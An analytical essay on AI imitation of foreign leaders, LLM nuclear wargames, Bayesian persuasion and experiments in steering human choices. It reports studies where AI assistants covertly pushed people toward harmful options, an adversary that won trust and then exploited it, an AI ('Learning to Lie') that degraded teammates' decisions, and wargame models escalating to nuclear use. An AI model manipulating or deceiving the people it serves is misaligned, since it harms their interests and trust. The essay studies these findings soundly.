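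The CIA later created a unit for such work under the psychiatrist Jerrold Post. President Jimmy Carter read its profiles of Menachem Begin and Anwar Sadat, the leaders of Israel and Egypt, before he brought them together at Camp David in 1978, and he praised the profiles afterwards. But a CIA profile that reached members of Congress in 1993 falsely claimed that Haiti's exiled president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, had received psychiatric treatment at a hospital in Montreal.

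People remember these profiles because they were strikingly right or wrong, so they are a poor guide to how accurate profiles usually are. Many others are too hedged to score. In December 1990, while Iraq occupied Kuwait, Post told Congress that Saddam Hussein would not fight to the end if he had a way out but would be extremely dangerous if cornered, a forecast that would have fitted almost anything Saddam did next.

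The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by asking experts for probabilities. From the 1980s to 2003 he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple statistical rules that assumed recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they had called impossible or nearly impossible later happened.

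Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, he and his colleagues found that some volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, consistently did much better than their peers. Most of the questions had a clear answer within months, and forecasters could revise their estimates as news came in. People can therefore forecast some political events well, but the only way to learn which events is to score many forecasts and compare them with those of a simple rule.

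### The CIA's chatbots

The CIA spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of the foreign presidents and prime ministers they study, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a January 2025 *New York Times* article. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology officer, cited it as an example of how quickly and cheaply the CIA could deploy a new application.

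That is roughly all the agency has confirmed. The *New York Times* article names no leader whom the tool imitates and gives no figure for its accuracy. It also doesn't support the Russian commentator Andrei Klintsevich's claim, reported by Al Jazeera, that the CIA has copies of Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping on which its officers rehearse pressure and blackmail.

The CIA's use of AI has grown since then. Defense One (2026) reported in April that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. But the number of projects does not show that any of them predicts a foreign leader's decisions well.

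People who discuss such tools often merge three claims. The weakest is that a model can play a leader plausibly enough that people who have studied him recognise his manner and reasoning. A stronger claim is that it can forecast a class of decisions better than chance, such as whether governments withdraw their ships after a warning. The strongest is that it can forecast what one leader will do in a crisis unlike any before it. The weakest claim can be true without the strongest, just as an actor can play Winston Churchill convincingly without knowing what Churchill would have done about an event after his death. The planners in the strait need the strongest claim to be true.

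### Playing a plausible leader

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested an AI opponent against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and NATO had to decide how to respond.

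The organisers told the model to weigh Russia's objectives, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation before making one national decision each turn. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of Norwegian aggression. The attachés recognised this mixture of legal argument, deniable action and military pressure as typically Russian. The mixture also divided them, with some wanting to keep pushing and others fearing they would lose the public argument.

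Four specialists on Russia reviewed the game and found the AI too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, and it never approached another head of government privately, as Russian leaders have often done in crises. It raised the pressure step by step, whereas the specialists thought the real Russia swings between restraint and sudden, disproportionate action. The simulated state also had none of the corruption, delays and bad information that hamper the real one.

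Wolfe traces much of this to the instructions. They penalised escalation, which rewarded caution, and gave the Putin government the greatest weight without describing Putin's habits, fears or tolerance for risk. They also left out Russian military intelligence. When one of the listed conditions changed, the weights moved by only 0.1, too little to change the AI's behaviour much. Other mistakes came from the model itself, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland.

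Wolfe suggests adding a profile of the leader, with triggers such as humiliation that would make him much more willing to take risks. This would probably make the model's portrayal more convincing. But the organisers would be writing the specialists' theory of Putin into the instructions and then asking the specialists whether the result looked like Putin. If the specialists are wrong about him, the model will be wrong in the same way, and they will find it realistic. Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of such behaviour is inherently difficult to check.

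*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published by the CIA, describes wargames that the agency designed with In-Q-Tel, the venture capital fund it helped found. In some of the fund's experiments, language models played historical foreign leaders, using descriptions drawn from sources such as Wikipedia. These characters could change the course of a game considerably, but the researchers did not test whether the characters made the same choices as the real leaders.

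They also found that a model's own tendencies can affect how it plays a character. Mistral 7B, a small model, often favoured diplomatic negotiation even when its character would not have. Larger models did this less. In an early trial, assistants that the team had tailored to different users behaved much alike. When an analyst questions an imitation of a foreign leader, the answers may therefore reflect both the leader's record and the underlying model's tendencies, with no easy way to separate the two.

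### Forecasting an opponent before each move

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) went beyond plausibility and measured forecasts. Payne, who teaches at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

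On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from 30 verbal descriptions of actions. Payne had assigned each a hidden value, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for nuclear war against cities. A formal protest scored 3, all-out conventional war 100 and a single tactical nuclear strike 450.

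The hidden values let Payne calculate how far each forecast was from the opponent's move.

| Model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression, by 43 points on average, and Gemini too much, by 55. In his text, Payne reports these averages for the nine open-ended games, which had no deadline except a distant limit of 40 turns, but the table in his appendix lists them for all 21 games.

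An average error of 85 points is significant even on a scale that reaches 1,000, because most of the ordinary moves are close together at the bottom. A model that predicted a formal protest when the opponent launched a full-scale conventional assault, which scored 80, would be off by 77 points, less than the average error.

Payne also doesn't compare the models with a simple rule, a test Tetlock did apply to his experts. Suppose that on each of 18 turns an opponent deploys tactical nuclear weapons without using them, a move worth 175 points, and on the nineteenth launches several nuclear strikes, worth 725. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last move is right 17 times and 550 points too low once. Its average error is about 31 points, lower than that of any of Payne's models, even though it fails to predict the nuclear strikes. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know how much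 skill the models' average errors reflect.

### When a deadline changed the opponent

In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and acted accordingly, and it lost every game against another model. Twelve other games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. If neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in these games and won six of the eight it played. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900.

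GPT-5.2's opponents kept predicting its moves from its earlier restraint. On the second-to-last turn of one game, Claude was close to outright victory and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Gemini made a similar mistake twice.

| Game | Forecast of GPT-5.2's move | What GPT-5.2 chose | Move after any accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standoff, against Claude | Nuclear demonstration (250) | Threat to strike cities (850) | 850 |
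| Fear of a first strike, against Gemini | Nuclear threat (350) | Final nuclear warning (950) | 1,000 |
| Regime survival, against Gemini | All-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | 1,000 |

The last column reflects a rule Payne added to simulate the confusion of war. Any move at the nuclear level had a 5–15% chance of being accidentally replaced with a move one to three steps higher. These accidents, not GPT-5.2's own choices, turned two of its attacks into general nuclear war. Even without the accidents, every forecast would have been at least 600 points too low.

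The accidents also gave the models false evidence about their opponents. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. No model told its opponent, though Payne had prompted them to consider it. Models tended to interpret an opponent's accident as deliberate aggression, so they judged the opponent partly by moves it had not chosen. The planners in the strait had the same difficulty with their rival's bluff.

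Accurate evidence did not always help the models predict their opponents. In the first-strike game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might hide preparations for a strategic strike, but forecast only a threat. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them in 60–70% of cases at higher levels. The other models could see its recent announcements and actions side by side, yet still failed to adapt. GPT-5.2 attributed the mismatch to Claude's poor control of its own behaviour, while Payne thinks it was deliberate. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a goal from bad planning also applies here.

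Deadlines may not fully explain GPT-5.2's change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the instructions warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, they said that defeat would destroy the regime and that the leader had to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

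In the experiment, AI systems predicted the behavior of other AI systems. Human leaders may be easier or harder to predict, because they have advisers, private fears and a long record that a model may have read about. All three companies have since released newer models, which may forecast better, but nobody appears to have published a direct replication with them.

### Where the escalation comes from

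At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of Payne's games, and no model chose any of the eight available concessions. If this is how language models usually behave, they would be poor stand-ins for human leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the models' training text, which they think covers the logic of coercion much better than the logic of backing down.

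In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suspect that escalation comes from the design of the games instead. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, each side set its own aims, and there were some nuclear demonstrations but no war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the crisis ended even more quietly. In the third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

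League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, while Payne's had to choose from a menu, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, with and without assigned aims and with and without a menu. Until someone does this, it remains possible that the high rate of nuclear use in Payne's games reflects the games' rules as much as the models.

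*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether the language of the instructions matters, since Payne had run all his games in English. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese. A foreign leader's intentions don't depend on the language an American analyst types in, so a large effect suggests that the answer reflects the model rather than the leader's intentions.

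The aims matter even more for prediction. An analyst who builds an imitation of the rival leader in the strait has to decide whether to tell it that he wants the islet, wants to avoid humiliation or wants to be left alone. If League and Dawson are right, that instruction could largely determine whether the imitation attacks. The prediction would then be a more detailed version of the analyst's own guess about the leader's goals, and inference methods struggle to recover those goals.

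### Comparisons with experts and with history

In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts and gave different answers when the scenario changed. Payne adds that the models did not reflect meaningful differences between the people involved, which is a serious fault in a model meant to imitate a particular person.

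Another comparison from the same year gave a different impression. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a game with two versions of the US National Security Council, one human and one AI. The players acting as China moved more aggressively against the AI council, apparently because they thought it wanted to minimise confrontation. The institute notes that these players were Americans, who may have assumed that China thinks as they do. Wargames like this compare AI only with human experts, who may be no better at predicting Beijing than the people Tetlock tested.

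Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, ran a much larger test in 2026. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied which country was making the decision. Eight models answered each version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8–23% of answers, depending on the model. They chose to use them less than 2% of the time.

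That rate is far below Payne's partly because each of his games gave the models many more chances to use nuclear weapons. His games averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a little under half of the games would include it. Payne found nuclear use in 95% of games, so his rules, stories or long exchanges probably also made the models more likely to choose it.

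Jensen and colleagues found that the models' answers depended heavily on the country. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when the decision-maker was North Korea and in about 10% when it was the United States. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models' advice therefore reflects some picture of each country. But the researchers had no correct answers for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the answers for North Korea match how it would act or only repeat its reputation.

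The models often answered the same question differently from one run to the next. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single answer from a model imitating a leader is therefore nearly useless. An analyst could run the imitation many times and treat the share of runs that gave each answer as its probability, but would first have to check that events given a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time.

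Running an AI imitation of a leader more times does not correct its bias, as League and Dawson point out, because every run shares it. Suppose planners run a model of a rival leader 1,000 times, and in 700 of the runs he recalls his ships. The margin of error is about three percentage points, but it applies only to the model's output. The chance that the real leader will recall his ships could be 20%.

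Historical crises are a better standard for judging models' predictions than other people's guesses. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, compares models' choices with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. It uses the International Crisis Behavior database, which the Snow Globe team has also connected to its software. This kind of comparison can show whether models escalate about as often as governments have, but not whether they would have predicted which governments would escalate.

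A model may also have read about the crisis it is supposed to predict. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. A test on the Cuban missile crisis would have the same weakness, because a model could get every move right from memory.

To avoid this, researchers can ask about events that haven't happened yet. ForecastBench, a continuing test from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores models and people on such questions. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best model, but that models were improving fast enough to catch up by around the end of 2026. This is good evidence that AI can forecast some kinds of event much better than chance. But many of the questions concern economic statistics, market prices or counts of violent incidents, which have long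 records, so the results may not carry over to decisions a leader makes in private.

### One leader in a new crisis

The strongest claim has almost no evidence behind it. Panda and Reddie point out that there has never been a nuclear war between states to learn from. A government could test its model on smaller crises, but it would need many of them. Suppose the model gives one of two outcomes a 70% chance in each crisis, and is right 70% of the time. It would take about 36 crises, on average, before the record favoured the model over a coin toss by 20 to 1, and a single leader is unlikely to face that many.

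League and Dawson suggest comparing AI players with the best strategies that mathematicians can calculate, with historical decisions and with human players. They accept that none of these comparisons is fully adequate. A frightened leader may not choose the best strategy, and there are fewest historical cases at the level of escalation where a forecast would matter most.

Payne's deadline games come closest to testing the strongest claim, because the models had to predict a familiar opponent in a situation that had changed that opponent's behaviour. Two of the three large prediction errors came one turn before the deadline, when GPT-5.2 was losing. A model of the rival leader in the strait might forecast his patrols and protests correctly for years, then fail in the same way when he believes he is about to lose.

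## From predicting choices to producing them

A model can forecast a leader's choices well and still be no help in changing them. Suppose the planners in the strait have records of 20 earlier confrontations with the same leader, far more than they would have in practice. Their government sent him a private letter in ten of these, and he withdrew in eight of those ten. In the ten without a letter, he withdrew twice. A model trained on the records would learn that he withdraws more often when a letter is sent, and its forecasts would be right about 80% of the time.

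The letters may still have had no effect. Perhaps diplomats wrote mainly when they heard that he already wanted to withdraw.

| | Letter sent | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| He already wanted to withdraw | Withdrew 8 times out of 8 | Withdrew 2 times out of 2 |
| He wanted to stay | Withdrew 0 times out of 2 | Withdrew 0 times out of 8 |

In both rows the leader does the same thing with or without a letter, so sending one to a leader who wants to stay would achieve nothing. To steer him, the planners need to know how his choice would change if they changed only what he sees. Past records rarely show this, because governments decide what to send partly by what they expect the other side to do. Experimenters avoid this problem by setting the inputs themselves, usually at random.

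### How far a rational target can be led

Even a target who reasons perfectly can be influenced. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow worked out by how much, in a theory they called Bayesian persuasion.

Suppose a defender expects a landing at beach A or beach B. It puts the chance of A at 30% and will send its only reserve there if that estimate reaches 50%. The attacker wants the reserve at A wherever the landing comes, because A is farther from the capital. With no further information, the defender always sends the reserve to B. If the attacker always revealed the landing site, the defender would send the reserve to A 30% of the time.

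The attacker can do better with a source that lies at a fixed rate. The source always reports "A" when the landing will be at A. It reports "A" with probability 3/7 when the landing will be at B, and "B" otherwise. The chance of an "A" report is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7, or 0.6. Half of these reports are true, so a defender who hears one puts the chance of a landing at A at 0.5, which is just high enough for the defender to send the reserve there. The reserve goes to A 60% of the time, even though the defender knows exactly how often the source lies.

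The defender has no reason to ignore the source. Keeping the reserve at B would put it in the right place 70% of the time. Following the reports also works 70% of the time, because the defender is right after every "B" report and half of the "A" reports. All the benefit goes to the attacker. But the attacker can't get the reserve sent to A more than 60% of the time, because the defender's estimated probability that the reserve belongs at A must average 0.3 across the reports, the same as before it received them.

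*Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) explains that the theory assumes both sides start with the same probabilities, the sender commits to a rule for releasing information, and the target knows the rule and updates its beliefs rationally. In war, commitment is the hardest of these conditions to achieve. An attacker that has settled on B would rather report "A" every time than three times in seven. A defender that expects this learns nothing from the report and keeps the reserve at B. Economists call such messages cheap talk, and *Information Bargaining* (2025) notes that commitment makes more cooperative outcomes possible than cheap talk does.

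| What the source does | What the defender believes about it | How often the reserve goes to A |
|---|---|---|
| Always tells the truth | The same | 30% |
| Reports "A" falsely three times in seven | The same | 60% |
| Always reports "A" | The same | 0% |
| Always reports "A" | It always tells the truth | 100% |

The last row is ordinary deception. It outperforms Bayesian persuasion as long as the defender is wrong about the source, as Germany was about Garbo. Once the defender finds out, it does only as well as the row above.

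Commitment has partial substitutes. According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that a sender does equally well without it if everyone can see which test the sender chose and can verify the result. In most other models without commitment, the sender does worse. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) examines a sender and a listener who can't bind themselves and for whom information takes time and effort. When very little time and effort are needed, the outcome can be anything from the sender's ideal to full disclosure, so the theory no longer gives a definite forecast. An attacker might partly make up for its inability to commit by moving real landing craft towards A, where the defender's satellites can count them, but it could hardly publish how often it bluffs.

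The attacker also needs to know how likely the defender already thinks A is. If the defender actually puts the chance of A at 0.2, the same "A" report raises it only to about 0.37, and the defender never moves the reserve. An attacker who isn't sure could have the source lie in a quarter of cases instead of three-sevenths. That would convince the defender under either belief, but would draw the reserve to A only about 48% of the time.

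### Training a machine to steer people

Real people don't update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and their mistakes create other ways to steer their decisions. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that a computer could find some of these ways by itself.

Their first task was a simple game. On each turn a person chose the left or right square on a screen and saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Using records of 484 people playing the game, the researchers trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from their previous choices and rewards. They then froze this network and trained a second program, the adversary, against it. Before each turn the adversary set which squares would pay, and it scored a point whenever the network, acting as a simulated player, chose the researchers' target square. The adversary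 had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply pay players for choosing the target.

The researchers then tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated players chose it 76% of the time.

In simulated games, the adversary placed rewards on the target square when the player was about to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to look there. If players tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try on the other square, the adversary put a reward on that square just after they left. Both squares held rewards equally often, but the players saw mostly the target's.

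This worked only with a good model of the player. The researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. It steered Q-learners to the target 73% of the time but steered simulated humans there only 58% of the time. The adversary trained for humans succeeded against Q-learners only 55% of the time.

In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary moved more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Its 139 players made 11.7 errors on average over 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect is small, but the adversary could change only the order of the symbols and had no information about the person playing.

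The third task is the closest to diplomacy. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units and could pass any number to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee chose how much to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. One version of the adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, made generous repayments early to win trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a version trained to be fair. The fair version also steered people, by encouraging them to invest enough for both sides to end with similar totals. A government could use the same technique to coax a rival into an arms agreement or a trap.

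Dezfouli and colleagues point out a weakness in their own method. The first network learns from records of people whom nobody was trying to steer. The adversary then pushes people into situations absent from those records, where the network's predictions may be poor. This problem would be worse for a model of a foreign leader, because it would start with far fewer records and planners would want to use it in an unusual crisis.

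### A contest between models and intuition

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to test whether a good psychologist could steer people as well as a neural network. Entrants had to bias people towards one of two options over 100 turns, again with exactly 25 rewards on each option. They could submit a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that adapted to each player, and could base either on a mathematical model of choice or on psychological intuition.

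There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed schedules, too many to test on people, but a computer with a model of the player can search for a good one. Dan and Loewenstein compared three schedules on simulated Q-learners. An intuitive schedule, which put all the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end, led them to choose the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimised for Q-learning reached 64%. One optimised for the wrong model, CATIE, reached only 53%, less than the intuitive schedule.

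CATIE was the better model with real people. It combines several tendencies, including following recent trends and repeating the last choice. According to AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, a press release about the results, the most effective schedule was based on CATIE and significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or intuition alone. The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that quantitative models are ready to be used to engineer behaviour.

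But that conclusion seems to apply only to fixed schedules, because the best result in the competition came from an intuitive idea. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe RaCaS, an adaptive program based on the hunch that people like to feel they have worked out a pattern. It rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth. If a player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until the player chose the target again. RaCaS drew 262 people to the target 69.8% of the time, about five points more than the best fixed schedule. The players won about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have won by choosing at random.

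Even among fixed schedules, the models' lead was narrow. *Behind RaCaS*, written by a member of the team, reports that the team's best fixed schedule, also designed by intuition, reached about 64% and did not differ significantly from the winner. Dezfouli's neural network and the RaCaS team's method, based on a hunch about patterns, both reached nearly 70%, although they were tested on different groups of people. A state without advanced AI may therefore be able to steer an opponent about as well as a state with it, at least in simple settings.

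### Looking for signs of steering

Someone with enough data might be able to detect this kind of influence. *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper by George, Iyer and colleagues, fitted very small neural networks to records from two of Dezfouli's tasks and examined where a person's preference would settle if one option kept paying nothing. Without steering, it settled slightly against that option, at −0.24 on the paper's scale. Under the adversary it settled at +1.11, so people continued to favour an option that had stopped rewarding them.

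The researchers propose to audit apps and websites by checking whether users' preferences have moved outside the normal range. They could also use people's behaviour before the steering began to predict fairly well who would be susceptible. The about 36% of people who resisted had started out nearly indifferent between the options.

To detect steering, an auditor would need a long record of similar choices and a sample of normal behaviour for comparison. An online shop has both, but a foreign ministry checking whether someone was steering its president would have a few dozen decisions at most, all made in different circumstances, and probably no period when it could be sure that nobody was trying.

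### Persuasion in conversation

Choices made for on-screen rewards differ greatly from diplomacy. Language models can instead use arguments to steer people, and researchers have tested this with far more participants.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical choices about purchases and personal conflicts, with an AI assistant to advise them. Some assistants were secretly designed to promote a harmful option. In the purchase scenarios, 61% of decisions moved to a harmful option after people talked to one of these assistants, compared with 28% with a neutral assistant. (These figures come from the results section; the abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the conflict scenarios, the rates were 42% and 13%. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of established psychological tactics made little difference.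 Most people still rated the manipulative assistants as helpful.

Nothing was at stake in those decisions, and the participants had been given the assistant to help them. People changed less when the subject was politics. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes an experiment conducted two months before the 2024 US presidential election, in which a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

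*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials, in which 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. People who talked to a model usually moved about ten points towards its position, and between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

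Information helped most. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, it was 27% more persuasive than when they just told it to be persuasive. The most persuasive settings also produced more false claims. In the combination that the researchers estimated would persuade best, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasiveness, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

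### Does it help to know the target?

An opponent model is useful for persuasion only if a message tailored to one person works better than a good generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by giving models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions nine further facts such as age, party and ideology. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and never by more than one point.

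Other researchers found larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people took part. GPT-4 with personal information about its debate opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human debater without that information. That would raise an even chance to about 64%. But because both the debater and the information differed, the comparison can't show how much the information contributed. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which AI messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic AI messages. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues suggest that the studies may disagree partly because they tailored messages in different ways.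 *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also describes the evidence as split.

The largest direct test found very little benefit, and it deserves the most weight. Its result applies less well to an intelligence agency's file on a president, which might contain his debts, illnesses and private quarrels. It was also a test of arguments, while a state can make threats and offer concessions as well. A good argument for lower taxes may work on most voters, but a promise to leave the islet alone has value only to a leader who fears losing it. Learning what an opponent wants could therefore matter a lot in bargaining even if it adds almost nothing to a political debate.

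### Opinions and actions

Planners in the strait care less about the rival leader's opinion of them than about whether he recalls his ships. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured actions as well as opinions. In the second of two studies, a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition.

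The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, and the researchers found no correlation between the two effects. The fact-heavy approach was the weakest of eight at getting signatures, although it still raised them by 16 points. The models changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but got signatures mainly from people who already supported it. In Crimea and Fortitude, too, the target already leaned the way the other side wanted. This suggests that a steerer is more likely to get a hesitant leader to act on a preference he already has than to give him a new one.

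Success at manipulating people may not carry over between countries or subjects either. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, investments and health supplements. The results in India differed significantly from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health, when the model had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate, it was less likely than a set of information cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. On public policy, it used manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies when told to and 9% when not, but using more of them did not consistently make it more successful.

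### From volunteers to heads of government

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI can steer serving leaders or their senior advisers. In the AI trials, the human persuaders were closer to an elite than the people being persuaded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved ordinary people's opinions 4.6 points further than champion debaters did. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. The advantage disappeared when the AI had to write as briefly and slowly as a human. A busy head of government is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour reading 300-word replies from a foreign chatbot.

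Experiments without AI give some reason to think that politicians share ordinary people's weaknesses in making decisions. In 2018 Lior Sheffer and colleagues published tests on serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than other citizens to persist with a failing course they had already invested in, and the wording of a risk strongly affected their choices. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer later compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both elites and the public. He concluded that scholars had exaggerated the differences in how the two groups make decisions. So it would be a mistake to dismiss the laboratory results just because the subjects were ordinary people. A stronger objection is that leaders make decisions in different situations.

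First, a leader may make the decision only once. RaCaS and Dezfouli's adversary had 100 turns to build a habit in a player, and could recover when the player departed from it. Political persuasion also works differently on a crowd than on one person. A message that moves everybody ten points can swing an election, because some voters are always close to changing sides. Suppose a single leader will withdraw his ships only if his willingness reaches 50 on a 100-point scale. A ten-point shift is enough if he starts at 45, but not if he starts at 30. An opponent model might be most useful for helping planners estimate how close a leader already is to withdrawing.

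High stakes could make him more careful or more frightened. Studies of volunteers who played for cents or signed a petition can't show which, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their petition results may not extend to more demanding actions.

How well advisers protect a leader from being steered depends on how the group decides. Suppose someone trying to steer the leader has a 70% chance of convincing each of five advisers, independently. If the leader follows the majority, the attempt succeeds 84% of the time. If any adviser can block the decision, it succeeds only 17% of the time. Real advisers aren't independent, since one false report may reach all five. Groups can also trust the wrong member. In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant modelled how three human teammates' trust in it changed, and used the model to make their decisions worse in a trivia game.

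Most of the volunteers heard one side, while a government has its own spies, satellites and allies. In the two-beach example, the attacker's best signal leaves the defender's estimate of the chance of A at exactly 0.5, so any evidence for B undoes it. Suppose the defender has a scout who is right 60% of the time. After an "A" report from the attacker's source, the scout will point to B half the time, which lowers the estimate to 0.4 and keeps the reserve at B. The reserve then goes to A only 30% of the time, no more than if the attacker had told the truth.

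An attacker that knew about the scout could have its source lie less often. If the source lied two times in seven instead of three in seven, an "A" report would raise the defender's belief to 0.6, and the defender would still send the reserve to A even if the scout contradicted the report. The reserve would go to A 50% of the time. So independent sources protect a government best when its opponent doesn't know about them or misjudges how good they are.

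Leaders also expect rivals to try to manipulate them. Even a little preparation can help ordinary people resist manipulation. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who learned how language models work by playing the role of one had 42% lower odds of giving in to an AI persuader. A president would not need such training to question the motive behind a letter from the government whose submarine has just left port.

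Dezfouli and colleagues tested their adversary on 157 strangers, and if it had failed they could have retrained it and tried again. The planners have only one rival leader, and their first test on him would be during the crisis itself. Before then, they could rehearse the letter and the submarine on their own officials, who don't share his fears, or on an AI imitation of him, which may only reproduce what they already believe about him.

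## When the opponent relies on AI advisers

Before the rival leader in the strait interprets the planners' letter, his staff might give it to an AI adviser, along with satellite reports and intercepted messages. An AI adviser is a system that summarises, forecasts or recommends for a human decision-maker. To steer the leader, the planners would then have to predict both the system's output and how he would respond to it.

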